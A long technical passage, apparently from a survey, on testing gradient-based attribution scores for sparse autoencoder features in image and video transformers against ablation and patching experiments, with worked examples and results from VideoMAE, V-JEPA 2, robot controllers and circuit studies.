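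The objection to setting a feature to zero is weaker for sparse features. Most are inactive at most tokens, so zero is often their most typical value. If the hand feature were inactive in the matched clip, zero would be the matched value and $\lambda$ would be exactly −1. Setting one feature to zero may still produce an unusual combination, such as an active "hand gripping a cup" feature with an inactive hand feature.

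Replacing a feature's activation with its average can be stranger than replacing it with zero. A feature that has activation 5 at 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere averages 0.05, a value it never takes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues object to mean ablation for this reason. Averaging whole activations is worse, because the mean of clips with a hand on the left and clips with a hand on the right contains a faint hand on both sides.

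Resampling replaces the feature's value with its value from a randomly chosen clip, and repeats this over many clips. Each replacement is a value the feature actually took, though it may not fit the rest of the scene. Copying all the features at a token from the same clip preserves their natural combination, but replaces more of the evidence at once and may be inconsistent with the neighbouring tokens.

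A gradient score cannot help in choosing between replacing a feature with its average and resampling it from reference clips. The estimate is linear in the replacement value, so its average over resampled values equals its value at their mean. Suppose the output is $\min(1, f)$ with $f = 3$, and the feature is 0 in half of the reference clips and 4 in the rest. Replacing it with the average of 2 leaves the output at 1. Resampling lowers the output to 0 half of the time, for an average loss of 0.5. The gradient estimate is zero for both methods, so finding the difference requires rerunning the model with the individual values.

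## Testing gradient scores against interventions

A gradient score predicts the result of an experiment, so the direct test is to run that experiment. When features are redundant, removing one alone can have a very different effect from removing it along with others, so anyone testing a score has to specify which effect it should predict.

### Setting up the test

It helps to choose the output and the edit before seeing any results, because five candidate outputs and five replacement values make 25 combinations, and one or two of them may agree well with the gradient by luck. The output might be, for example, the "left to right" logit minus the "right to left" logit, and the edit might set one feature to zero at every token while keeping the reconstruction error. The prediction is then the sum of that feature's scores over the whole clip.

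The next step is to divide the clips into two sets, one for scoring features and one for ablating them. Clips from the same recording should stay in the same set, since near-copies in both would mean the sets weren't independent. In Tiwari and colleagues' language-model tests, the chosen features had a smaller advantage when the data was split this way.

Ablating features on held-out clips allows two tests. Comparing each clip's ablation effects with gradient scores computed on the same clip tests the linear estimate. Comparing the ablation effects with the average scores from the first set tests whether the ranking carries over to new clips. A method can pass one test and fail the other. For example, the gradient may accurately estimate the effect of a red-cup feature in every clip, but the feature may rank highly only because the first set happened to contain many red cups.

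The test has to include low-scoring features to catch misses as well as false alarms. Suppose 5,000 of the 6,144 features in a VideoMAE dictionary score close to zero, and the experimenter ablates a random 50 of them. If none of the 50 has a large effect, then at 95% confidence up to 6% of the 5,000, or about 300 features, could still have one. The random groups that Kramár and colleagues use can narrow this range. Testing 200 features from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking on 100 held-out clips takes 20,000 forward passes, or a little over three minutes at 100 passes a second.

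The top features also need a fair comparison. A feature drawn at random from the dictionary is a weak control, because it is probably inactive in the clip and ablating it will change nothing. A better control is another active feature whose ablation moves the activation equally far. For zero ablation, the size of the edit is

$$S_i = \lVert d_i \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t f_{i,t}^2}$$

A feature with a unit-length decoder direction has an edit size of 40 whether its activation is 4 at each of 100 tokens or 40 at a single token, so it helps to match controls on the number of active tokens as well as edit size. If the top-ranked features still have larger effects than their matched controls, the gradient provides information beyond activation strength.

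### What each measure leaves out

After measuring the actual effects, the experimenter has to summarise how well the estimates match them. The common measures of agreement can give very different impressions of the same results, as an example with six imaginary features shows. The numbers are contributions, so a positive number means the feature supports the class.

| Feature | Actual effect | Gradient estimate |
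|---|---|---|
| Hand motion | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Cup motion | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Hand shape | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Sleeve | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Shadow | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Table edge | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit. It is 0.95 here, even though the gradient entirely missed the second most important feature. The hand-motion feature is so far from the others that it largely determines the line. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.47.

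Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0.54 here, compares only the order of the features, so one extreme value can't dominate it. But it gives as much weight to the order of the sleeve, shadow and table edge as to the order of the features that matter. In a real dictionary, where thousands of features have effects near zero, rank correlation may mostly reflect noise.

Sign agreement is the share of features whose estimate and effect have the same sign. In the table, it is three out of six, and two of the three failures involve effects of 0.03 or less. Guo and colleagues found sign agreement of over 90% in language models, but this does not measure whether the sizes were right.

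Recall of the top $k$ is the share of the $k$ features with the largest actual effects that are also among the $k$ with the highest scores. For $k = 3$ it is two thirds, because the top three by score include the sleeve instead of the cup. This is the most useful measure for someone who wants a shortlist, but it ignores order within the list and can change a lot with $k$. It also requires the actual effects of all the features. If only a sample of the low-scoring features is tested, each represents many others, so finding one important feature among 50 sampled from 5,000 suggests that about 100 important features have low scores.

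Multiplying every estimate by ten would leave all four measures unchanged. Anyone who uses the size of a score should therefore also report the average absolute error (0.165 here) or the slope of the best-fitting line.

Deletion and insertion curves test the ranking by cumulatively removing or restoring features, from the highest score down. A good ranking gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. But the effect of each step depends on the earlier ones. In the example where either the hand or the cup is enough, the classifier's score drops only when the second of the two features is removed, and it recovers fully when the first is restored.

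Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, raises a related objection to deletion tests on image patches. The early removals dominate the area under the deletion curve, and the least important tenth of the patches is removed only after the other nine tenths are gone, so the curve gives little information about what that last tenth does in an intact image.

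Lastly, one can keep only the selected features and replace everything else. If $M$ is the output, the share of behaviour that the set $C$ preserves is

$$F(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(\text{all}) - M(\varnothing)}$$

where $M(\varnothing)$ is the output with every feature replaced. With a logit difference of 6 in the intact network, 1 with everything replaced and 5 with only the chosen set, the share is 0.8. A share can exceed 1 when the omitted features opposed the class. An average near 1 can therefore conceal large errors, such as a share of 0.6 on half the clips and 1.4 on the rest. It also matters what happens to the reconstruction error. Keeping it in both runs may preserve much of the prediction before any feature goes back in.

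### Randomising the weights

A score can agree with ablation partly because active features tend to have larger effects than inactive ones. Randomising the network's weights helps expose scores that depend mostly on the input. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check for heat maps of image classifiers. They compared maps from the trained network with maps from the same network with random weights. Some popular methods produced nearly the same map for both, so those maps couldn't have depended much on what the network had learned.

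For sparse features, the cleanest randomisation test randomises only the layers above the SAE. This leaves the feature activations and any ranking by activation unchanged, but the sensitivities should change completely.

A contribution is a feature's activation multiplied by its sensitivity, so some of the original ranking can remain after layers are randomized. In the earlier example, the hand scored 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the table top scored 8 × 0.01 = 0.08. If the random layers gave both features a sensitivity of 0.05, the hand would score 0.15 and the table top 0.40, so the more active feature would rank higher. Over a whole dictionary, the most active features will tend to have large scores in both the trained and the random network. The experimenter should therefore compare the sensitivities and signs as well as the sizes of the contributions.

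Checking that scores change when the network's weights are randomised is a weak test, because randomly generated scores would change too. A stricter test also ablates features in the randomised network and compares the effects with the gradient scores. The gradient should predict those effects about as well as the curvature of the random layers allows, because it uses the network's actual derivatives whether or not the weights are trained.

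Randomising the layers below the SAE instead tests whether the features themselves depend on training. The old SAE would no longer fit the activations, so the experimenter would have to train a new one on the randomised network.

### Heat maps built from feature scores

Šula tried a related control that keeps the image model's trained weights but randomly shuffles the SAE's decoder directions. The study starts with TransMM, which combines attention weights with their gradients to make a heat map of image patches. It then adjusts the map with gradient scores for sparse features.

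For each patch $t$, Šula sums the contributions of all the features and standardises the total against the other patches, using the median and the typical distance from it. If $\hat{s}_t$ is the result, the patch gets a weight of

$$w_t = c^{\tanh(\kappa \hat{s}_t)}$$

With $c = 10$, the weight ranges from 0.1 to 10, and a patch with a typical score gets a weight of 1. The constant $\kappa$ sets how steeply the weight changes with the score. The weights multiply each patch's attention before TransMM produces its map.

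Three measures tested the maps. Faithfulness Correlation replaces random sets of 20 patches with the image's average colour and correlates the fall in the logit with the sum of the patches' scores. Pixel Flipping is a deletion curve applied to whole patches. SaCo removes groups of patches separately, so earlier removals do not affect later ones. It then compares every pair of groups and weights each comparison by the difference in their scores.

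Suppose three groups have scores of 5, 3 and 1, and removing each one lowers the class probability by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. The first two groups are in the wrong order, and their scores differ by 2. The other two pairs are in the right order, with differences of 4 and 2. SaCo is then (4 + 2 − 2) / (4 + 2 + 2) = 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Šula's project page, *Feature-Gradient Attribution* (2025), gives these results on test images:

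| Images and measure | TransMM | With feature scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, SaCo | 0.459 | 0.507 |
| Chest X-rays, Faithfulness Correlation | 0.309 | 0.442 |
| Chest X-rays, Pixel Flipping (lower is better) | 93.17 | 83.06 |
| ImageNet, SaCo | 0.250 | 0.337 |
| ImageNet, Faithfulness Correlation | 0.314 | 0.358 |
| ImageNet, Pixel Flipping (lower is better) | 8.83 | 8.52 |

Results on a third dataset, of endoscopy images, also improved on every measure, but the reported gains differ. The project page lists a 44.3% gain on SaCo, while the thesis lists 34.8% as the largest gain on any dataset.

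The improvement also depends on the measure. The supplement to *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* reports that in validation tests on ImageNet, strengthening the weights by raising $c$ from 2 to 20 improved SaCo from 0.340 to 0.426 but worsened Pixel Flipping from 8.15 to 8.52.

These results support the total score of a patch, but not the scores of individual features. A total of 0.6 might come from two features contributing 0.3 each, or from one contributing 0.9 and another contributing −0.3. Both cases would produce the same heat map, and none of the three measures involves ablating individual features to distinguish them.

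The shuffled-decoder control is also inconclusive. Šula says it preserves reconstruction quality while removing the link between features and concepts, but pairing the activations with the wrong directions rebuilds a different vector. The patch's total then becomes the gradient times the wrong activation, so the real SAE could beat this control by supplying roughly the right one. Multiplying the gradient by the model's own activation would be a more informative comparison, because it uses exactly the right activation without an SAE.

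### Estimated and actual patches in two robot models

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares gradient estimates with real interventions in robot controllers, although the interventions patch whole layers rather than sparse features. Wulff and Cangelosi tested two models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten household-style tasks and changed only the instruction. Some changes were mild, such as a synonym, while others reversed a direction, named an object that wasn't in the scene or deleted the instruction.

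For each layer of the part of the model that generates movements, they estimated how much the output would change if the attention result from the original instruction replaced the one from the altered instruction. They then actually made this replacement in some of the layers.

In GR00T N1.7, the gradient estimates were a good substitute for patching, with a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a rank correlation of 0.972. The same method was useless on the same tasks in π0.5, where the Pearson correlation was 0.089, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.49), and the rank correlation was 0.097.

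Reversed directions caused the most serious errors. At four layers of π0.5, the gradient predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but the real effects were between −0.05 and −0.35, so the estimates had the wrong sign and were far too small in magnitude. Leaving out the direction changes raised the rank correlation to 0.251 but hardly affected the Pearson correlation (0.097), so direction explains only part of the error.

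Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the direction changes may have pushed the model past a threshold or into saturation. The choice of output may also have contributed, because they measured the squared error between the predicted and demonstrated movements, which is nonlinear even if the network is linear. A logit doesn't add this nonlinearity. But GR00T N1.7 used the same kind of output, so the output can't be the whole explanation. The models also differ in how instructions reach the movement generator. GR00T N1.7 has dedicated attention layers for this, while π0.5 shares attention with its vision-language network. The researchers treat any link between this difference and their results as a hypothesis.

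Replacing a layer's whole attention output is a much larger edit than removing one sparse feature, so the estimates for features in π0.5 might well be better. Even so, a good correlation in VideoMAE would not justify skipping the test in V-JEPA 2. The estimates may also fail for the direction of a push, since they failed on "left" and "right", although in this study the direction was in the text, not the moving image.

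### Edge circuits in vision transformers

Researchers can also test a ranking with sets of components. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (April 2026) searched two still-image transformers for the connections that matter to a particular class. Each connection, or edge, carries the output of one attention head or per-token network to a later part of the model.

The Vi-CD method uses pairs of images. One shows an object, such as a zebra, and the other is the same picture after software has replaced the zebra with plausible background. Vi-CD removes edges one at a time, replacing each edge's value with its value from the zebra-free picture. If the zebra logit hardly changes, the edge stays removed, and the search continues with the reduced network. The search for each class used 128 images that the model had classified correctly.

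They compared this search with two gradient-based rankings, edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG. Syed and colleagues' EAP uses one gradient per edge, while EAP-IG averages several gradients along a path. For each method, they kept the highest-ranked edges and measured how often the reduced network still recognised the class.

In a transformer trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD kept nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD for comparable accuracy, and using 10 steps instead of 3 made little difference. Plain EAP performed close to random pruning throughout. The three methods ranked the same way in OpenCLIP, an image model trained with captions.

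This result is discouraging for plain gradients in vision, but it doesn't measure how well they predict the effects of single edits. Vi-CD updates the network after every removal, so if two edges carry the same evidence, it can remove one and then detect that the other has become essential. EAP scores every edge once, in the intact network, so it might predict the effect of each single patch accurately and still choose a poor set of edges. A fairer test of the scores would patch edges individually and compare the results with the estimates.

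Another weakness is that Żukowska and colleagues measured accuracy only on images of the target class, so a reduced network for zebras would score 100% even if it labelled every image "zebra". They report that combined circuits for two classes could tell those classes apart without extra training, which makes this failure less likely. A video study could check for it by including clips of the opposite movement.

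Repeated searches for the same class found different circuits. The overlap between two runs, measured as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, was between 0.6 and 0.8. For example, two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67. The researchers attribute the differences to redundancy. If they are right, failing to recover one particular circuit shouldn't count against a gradient ranking, because another circuit might work equally well.

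They also tested circuits by using them to reduce an error in OpenCLIP, which often names a misleading word printed on a photograph instead of the object. After finding the edges responsible, the researchers weakened the word's signal along them. For large printed words, the attack success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. The small loss of accuracy is more impressive than the drop in successful attacks, because they chose the intervention's strength to cut those attacks by about 90%. Random circuits of the same size did not reproduce this pattern.

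### Blurring pixels and removing features

People often test a feature by hiding the part of the picture where it is active. This can give a very different result from ablating the feature, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* found in June 2026. The study used ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional image classifier that identified 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Its last feature layer divides each picture into a 7 by 7 grid, and an SAE with 8,192 features explained 99.8% of the variance in that layer.

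The researcher picked eight features that seemed to represent recognisable things, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and for each one took the 50 test patches where it was most active. One test blurred the patch, alone or with its neighbours. The other set the feature to zero, at that position or across the whole image.

| Intervention | Average fall in the correct logit | Predictions changed |
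|---|---|---|
| Blur the marked patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the marked patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Remove the feature at one position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Remove the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |

Removing random features instead had an average effect of 0.000. The study doesn't describe matching the random features to the chosen ones by activation, so this control can't show whether the chosen features mattered more than other active ones.

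The two tests ranked the features differently. One feature was most active on flap track fairings, the housings that cover the flap mechanism under a wing. Blurring its patch and the neighbouring ones caused the largest fall of the eight, 5.85, and changed 54% of the predictions, but removing the feature everywhere caused the smallest fall, 0.012.

These results don't contradict each other, because the interventions change different things. To first order, a blur changes the logit by

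$$\Delta L_{\text{blur}} \approx \sum_{i,t} (d_i \cdot g_t)\,\Delta f_{i,t} + \sum_t g_t \cdot \Delta e_t$$

where $\Delta f_{i,t}$ and $\Delta e_t$ are the changes that the blur causes in each feature and in the reconstruction error. Ablating one feature removes only that feature's own contribution.

If blurring a hand lowers the hand feature from 3 to 1, and the logit's sensitivity to that feature is 0.2, this change lowers the logit by 0.4. If the blur also lowers the logit by 0.2 through each of ten other features, such as those for fingers, sleeve and shadow, the total drop is 2.4. Ablating the hand feature alone lowers the logit by only 0.6. Both numbers are correct because the region contains a lot of evidence, and the hand feature accounts for a modest part of it.

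The aircraft results fit this account. Extending the blur to the neighbouring patches made the marked feature's activation fall about five times as much, but it made the logit fall more than nine times as much. Much of the extra fall in the logit probably came through other features. Blurring itself also does damage, since blurring a random area of the same size lowered the logit nearly a quarter as much as blurring the marked area.

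Removing the feature at one position did so little partly because of where the SAE sits in the network. The classifier averages all 49 positions before computing the logits, so editing one of them has at most a small influence on the average. Because so little of the network lies above this layer, a gradient score would probably have predicted the small effects well. The study didn't compute gradient scores, so its results are not evidence against them.

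Ablating a feature can also change the prediction when blurring the input does not. The hand may be visible in many frames of a video, so blurring it in one might hardly weaken a motion feature whose evidence comes from all the others. Ablating that feature throughout the clip could still change the prediction. Blurring only the patch where a feature is most active can also miss part of what activates it. For example, Han and colleagues describe an image feature for a roaring face that depends on the eyes and nose as well as the open mouth.

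Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* that evidence for a class in vision transformers forms through interactions between patches over several layers, so methods that perturb the input often fail to isolate the contribution of the internal representation at one patch.

An attribution can also pass a test on the output even though the changed pixels make the network compute that output differently from how it does for the original image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tested attributions optimised to preserve an image classifier's output. In the transformer DeiT-Small, the unconstrained version could make the model predict the target class from an entirely black image in 99.5% of cases. A constrained version reduced this to 0.1% and kept the internal activations closer to their original values.

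An experimenter can connect the two kinds of test by blurring the region and then restoring one feature to its original activation. If the blur lowers the logit by 4.5 and restoring the feature raises it by 0.1, that feature alone can recover about 2% of the drop. Restoring a group of features measures how much of the drop they can recover together. Attribution patching from the blurred run can estimate the effect of restoring each feature individually, for all features at once.

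## What ablation has shown in video transformers

No published study appears to have run these tests on gradient scores for sparse features in a video classifier. Among related studies, Han and colleagues use gradients with SAE features, but only in still images, and they trace a feature back to image patches instead of forward to a class. Several groups have, however, measured what happens when they remove clusters of tokens, attention heads, probe inputs, whole subspaces or single tokens from inside a video transformer. Because they removed different things and chose them in different ways, their results bear on gradient scores to different degrees.

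### Masking one concept, then many

Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) ran the earliest of these experiments in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, using clustering rather than SAEs to find concepts. Their method, VTCD, takes the keys from every attention head on 30 clips. In each clip, it groups neighbouring tokens with similar keys into about a dozen connected regions of space and time. It then groups similar regions from different clips, and each group is a concept. For the class "dropping something into something", the top concept in a fine-tuned VideoMAE covered the object until it fell, and then the object together with its container.

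A concept of this kind is a set of tokens. Masking it sets the whole representation at those tokens to zero, a much larger edit than removing one SAE feature. Masking one concept still had little effect on the output. The researchers attributed this to the robustness of transformers to small changes in their attention layers.

They therefore masked many concepts at once. Their scoring method, CRIS, draws $K$ random sets of concepts from all layers and heads, masks one whole set per run, and records how much performance drops. The score of concept $i$ is

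$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(D - D_k)\,\mathbb{1}[i \in C_k]$$

where $D$ is the performance of the intact network, $D_k$ is its performance with set $C_k$ masked, and the last factor is 1 if the set contains concept $i$ and 0 otherwise. Kowal and colleagues used 4,000 random sets for VideoMAE.

This helps in the example where either the hand or the cup is enough. If each set contains a random half of the concepts, a quarter of the runs mask both, so the hand and the cup each score 0.25. If they were masked one at a time, each would score zero.

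The formula ranks the concepts correctly, but it can give a concept with no effect a score above zero. A table-top concept that does nothing is masked in half of the runs, and the hand and the cup are also missing in a quarter of those, so it scores 0.125. The random-group check of Kramár and colleagues would give the table top 0, because it also uses the runs that leave a component intact.

### A gradient ranking tested on VideoMAE

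Kowal and colleagues compared CRIS with three other ways of ranking concepts: at random, by the effect of masking each concept alone, and by integrated gradients. They removed concepts cumulatively, once from the top of each ranking and once from the bottom. They tested VideoMAE, averaging the results over ten Something-Something V2 classes, and TCOW, a model that tracks an object even while something hides it.

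CRIS did much better than the random order and the single masks in both models. Integrated gradients did about as well as CRIS on TCOW but much worse on VideoMAE. This seems to be the only published comparison of a gradient ranking with a masking-based ranking for concepts inside a video classifier.

Redundancy may be part of the reason. In a side experiment, the researchers cut their concepts from random crops of the video and scored them with both single masks and CRIS. They then removed the least important concepts first, which should preserve performance if the ranking is good. Replacing single masks with CRIS raised the result from 0.300 to 0.607 on VideoMAE, but only from 0.274 to 0.284 on TCOW, so concepts seem to duplicate each other more in VideoMAE.

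This can't be the whole explanation. With VTCD's own concepts, single masks did badly on both models, while integrated gradients did badly on only one. Also, if the gradient path moved all concepts together, it should have given redundant concepts some credit.

The result is a good reason not to rely on integrated gradients alone when choosing a set of concepts to remove from VideoMAE. It is weaker evidence on whether a gradient predicts the effect of one edit. Masking one concept barely changed the output, and a gradient could have predicted that small effect correctly but still ranked the concepts poorly for cumulative removal. The linear estimate is also less reliable for an edit as large as zeroing whole tokens.

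VideoMAE's performance on the chosen classes rose as the researchers removed up to 70% of the least important concepts. They also applied CRIS to whole attention heads for six classes in which something spills, ranking the heads on training clips and measuring accuracy on validation clips.

| Heads removed | Accuracy on the spill classes | Billions of operations per clip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 180.5 |
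| 33% | 41.4% | 121.5 |
| 50% | 37.8% | 91.1 |

Some of the removed heads must have been lowering the score of the right answer, at least in combination. Ranking by signed score would remove such heads first, but ranking by absolute value would protect them. The gain could also have come from the pruned model labelling more clips as spills, which would raise accuracy on these six classes. Accuracy on six classes doesn't show what the model does with the other 168.

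### Removing features from a probe

Dokme and Vishwanath trained a linear probe to predict the action in Something-Something V2 clips from SAE features of DINOv2. They then removed features only from the probe's input, setting those with the largest probe weights to zero and applying the same probe again.

They repeated this with a second SAE, trained with an extra term that rewards it for using the same features at the same position in consecutive frames. The table gives the probe's accuracy.

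| Features removed | Standard SAE, largest weights | Standard SAE, random | Temporal SAE, largest weights | Temporal SAE, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | 19.1% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 18.1% | 19.2% | 10.9% | 20.4% |
| 50 | 16.3% | 19.2% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 17.4% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| 500 | 17.3% | 18.7% | 14.1% | 17.4% |

With the standard SAE, removing 50 heavily weighted features lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, while removing 50 random ones did not lower it. With the temporal SAE, ten features accounted for nearly half of the accuracy. With both SAEs, removing more features could restore some of the lost accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the mix of positive and negative weights in a probe with many classes, so some of the later removals took away support for wrong answers.

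The experiment tests choosing features by weight alone, which ignores how active each feature is. Ranking them by gradient score might pick a set whose ablation does more damage. The experiment doesn't test whether a gradient can predict the effect of an ablation, because the gradient estimate is always exact for a linear probe.

In one of their controls, they trained an SAE with random, frozen decoder directions, so that only the encoder could learn. The probe reached 19.6% on its features, compared with 19.7% with a learned decoder. A good probe result therefore doesn't depend on the decoder directions, whereas gradient scores and ablations inside the network do.

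### What flicker does to a score

The flicker that Dokme and Vishwanath found in TopK features matters more for attribution than their probe experiment does. Suppose that, without the TopK quota, a hand feature would have an activation of 3 at four successive time steps, with a sensitivity of 0.1. It would contribute 0.3 at each step, or 1.2 in total. If the quota excludes it at the second and fourth steps, its total falls to 0.6, and the missing 0.6 goes to other features or to the reconstruction error. Ablating the feature throughout the clip would then remove only half as much. The gradient score and the ablation result would match, but both would understate how long the hand mattered.

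Smoothing the activations afterwards didn't work. The best of three smoothing methods raised the correlation between consecutive frames only from 0.277 to 0.280, and it cut the probe's accuracy from 19.1% to 7.1%. The other two lowered the correlation, although the paper describes all such smoothing as improving it. The extra training term raised the correlation to 0.299, with slightly higher probe accuracy. Also requiring a fifth of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself brought the correlation as high as 0.462, above the 0.435 of the raw activations.

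However, that version explained only 28% of the variance, compared with 45% for the standard SAE. Using it for attribution would give steadier feature time courses but leave over 70% of the variance in the reconstruction error. The extra term may also be less useful for a real video model, since it made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy on VideoMAE.

### A test that position features cannot pass

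Li and colleagues prove that a feature that responds only to position cannot be expected to pass their moving-ball test. Let $f_t$ be the feature's activation at the token that contains the ball at time step $t$, and let $\tau_t$ be some property of the motion, such as the ball's speed. For each clip, they compute the covariance of $f_t$ and $\tau_t$ over time.

The trick is in how they place the ball. Its starting point is random, independent of its motion, and drawn from an area larger than the screen, so that at every time step the ball is equally likely to be at any visible position. A feature that depends only on the ball's current position then has the same expected activation $\mu$ at every time step, and its expected covariance is

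$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{E}[f_t]\,(\tau_t - \bar\tau) = \frac{\mu}{T}\sum_t(\tau_t - \bar\tau) = 0$$

because deviations from an average always sum to zero. If the average covariance over 3,000 clips is clearly different from zero, the feature must depend on something besides the ball's position. The test flagged nothing in DINOv2, which can't compare frames.

The proof fails if covariance is replaced with correlation, the more familiar measure, because correlation divides each clip's covariance by the feature's spread in that clip, which gives some clips more weight than others. Li and colleagues construct a pure position feature whose average covariance is zero but whose average correlation is −1/3.

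Passing the test doesn't show what a feature represents. A feature that varies with speed may encode another property that changes with speed. A feature that passes may not even need several frames. Position features, by definition, can't use the frame number, so a feature that only marks late moments in the clip could also pass. Failing the test isn't conclusive either, because a feature for a hand moving left won't respond to the ball if it responds only to hands.

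### Erasing the flagged features

Li and colleagues then asked whether the classifiers need the features that passed. They took the decoder directions of all the flagged features and removed, from every token, the part of the activation that any mixture of those directions could produce. If $P$ is the projection onto these mixtures, the edit is

$$x'_t = x_t - P x_t$$

This removes more than the flagged features, because other features and the reconstruction error usually point partly along the same directions and lose those parts too. In VideoMAE, 109 directions can span up to 14% of the 768 dimensions.

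For comparison, they erased equal numbers of features with almost no sign of motion, features in between, and unflagged features drawn at random. The table gives accuracy on ten Something-Something V2 clips per class.

| Erased features | VideoMAE (109 features) | V-JEPA 2 (62) | TimeSformer (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 68.1% | 49.5% |
| Flagged as motion | 57.2% | 57.8% | 46.0% |
| In between | 59.5% | 55.8% | 43.7% |
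| Almost no sign of motion | 60.2% | 54.0% | 45.5% |
| Random | 60.2% | 56.2% | 49.0% |

Of the four feature sets, erasing the motion features did the most damage only in the fine-tuned VideoMAE, where it exceeded the damage from erasing random features by three points, or about 52 of the 1,740 clips. Erasing the motion features did the least damage of the four in V-JEPA 2 and the third most in TimeSformer.

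The sets had equal numbers of features but not necessarily equal activity. The flagged features had to respond to a white ball on a grey background, whereas a feature for table tops might be strongly active in half of the natural clips. Erasing the table-top feature would then be the larger edit. A gradient score takes this into account, and it extends easily to a whole subspace:

$$\hat\Delta = -\sum_t g_t \cdot P x_t$$

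One backward pass per clip would be enough to compare all four sets this way. In VideoMAE, the SAE was on the last layer, with only the readout after it, so the estimate should be close to the real change in the logit.

The researchers also tried a task that should depend heavily on motion. They chose 35 pairs of classes that differ in one aspect of movement, such as pushing left or right, and restricted the model's choice to the two classes in each pair.

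| Model | Accuracy before erasure | Change, motion features | Change, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | 95.4% | −2.1 points | −0.9 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 95.1% | −1.7 | −2.2 |
| TimeSformer | 91.4% | −1.1 | −0.1 |

They take this as considerable evidence that the models make no special use of the flagged features, even for these pairs. But accuracy is an insensitive measure here. When a model starts at 95% accuracy, an edit could halve the gap between the two logits in most clips without changing the predicted label.

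Li and colleagues suggest that the readout might compute motion itself, by combining the ball's position in one frame with its slightly different position in the next. V-JEPA 2's four-layer probe could do this because it contains attention. A readout that averages all the tokens first, as VideoMAE's probably does, could not, because the average ignores order. This is consistent with the flagged features mattering most in VideoMAE. Much of the information about order could still be in the many features that the ball never activated, or in the reconstruction error.

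### Forcing a feature to an extreme value

Li and colleagues also set single features to +150 or −150 at every token and checked whether the predicted label switched to the opposite class. They called a feature a "flipper" if it did this for at least half of a pair's clips. Across two lists of ten pairs each, they found six such flips among VideoMAE's motion features and none among an equal number of features with almost no sign of motion. The counts for the two groups were similar in the other models, with five against four in V-JEPA 2 and three against four in TimeSformer.

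These results are weak evidence about which features drove the original predictions. An activation of 150 is large compared with the features' usual values, and the edit applies it even at tokens where the feature was inactive. A gradient computed on the original clip is unlikely to predict the effect of such a large edit. A milder edit, tripling the activations of all the motion features together, changed accuracy by half a point or less in every model.

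### A direction of motion spread over dozens of dimensions

An object's direction of motion may be hard to erase because it takes up so much of the representation. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) applied linear probes to every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. On synthetic clips of a moving ball, the probes could recover speed from the earliest layers, but direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network.

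To count the dimensions involved, the researchers trained a probe for the ball's direction, removed the part of the activation that the probe used, and trained another probe on the rest. They repeated this until the probes did no better than chance, which took about 40 to 50 rounds at one third of the depth and up to 80 near the output.

Editing the activations along one probe's axis left the decoded direction more than 80° from the target on average, compared with 90° for random guessing. Editing them along all of the axes at layer 8 reduced the error to below 0.5°.

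Suppose a classifier's preference for "left to right" over "right to left" depends on 45 such axes, which together contribute 4.5 to the logit difference. If they contribute equally, each one scores 0.1 and ranks below many unrelated features. Each score is accurate, but a list of the top ten features would miss the direction of motion. Scoring the subspace as a whole, as in the formula for erasure above, would recover the 4.5, but only if the axes' contributions add up. If the axes duplicate each other, the joint gradient can also be close to zero.

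This may also explain the small effects in V-JEPA 2. Of the 62 features that Li and colleagues erased, 57 had passed the test for acceleration, so erasing them may have left most of the code for direction in place.

The steering result has the same limit as the probe experiment on DINOv2. Joseph and colleagues moved the activations along axes from probes and measured success with a probe, so they did not show that a classifier would change its label. Li and colleagues add that a probe for motion might be detecting position. For example, if every ball started in the middle of the picture, the side it ended up on would reveal its direction.

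In another experiment, Joseph and colleagues did interfere with the network's own computation, although they again used probes to measure the effect. At the depth where direction becomes readable, some attention heads attend mainly to nearby tokens. The researchers suppressed this local attention in space, in time, or in both.

| Local attention suppressed | Direction of motion ($R^2$) | Possible or impossible event | Still-image classification |
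|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| In space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| In time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| In both, over a smaller neighbourhood | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

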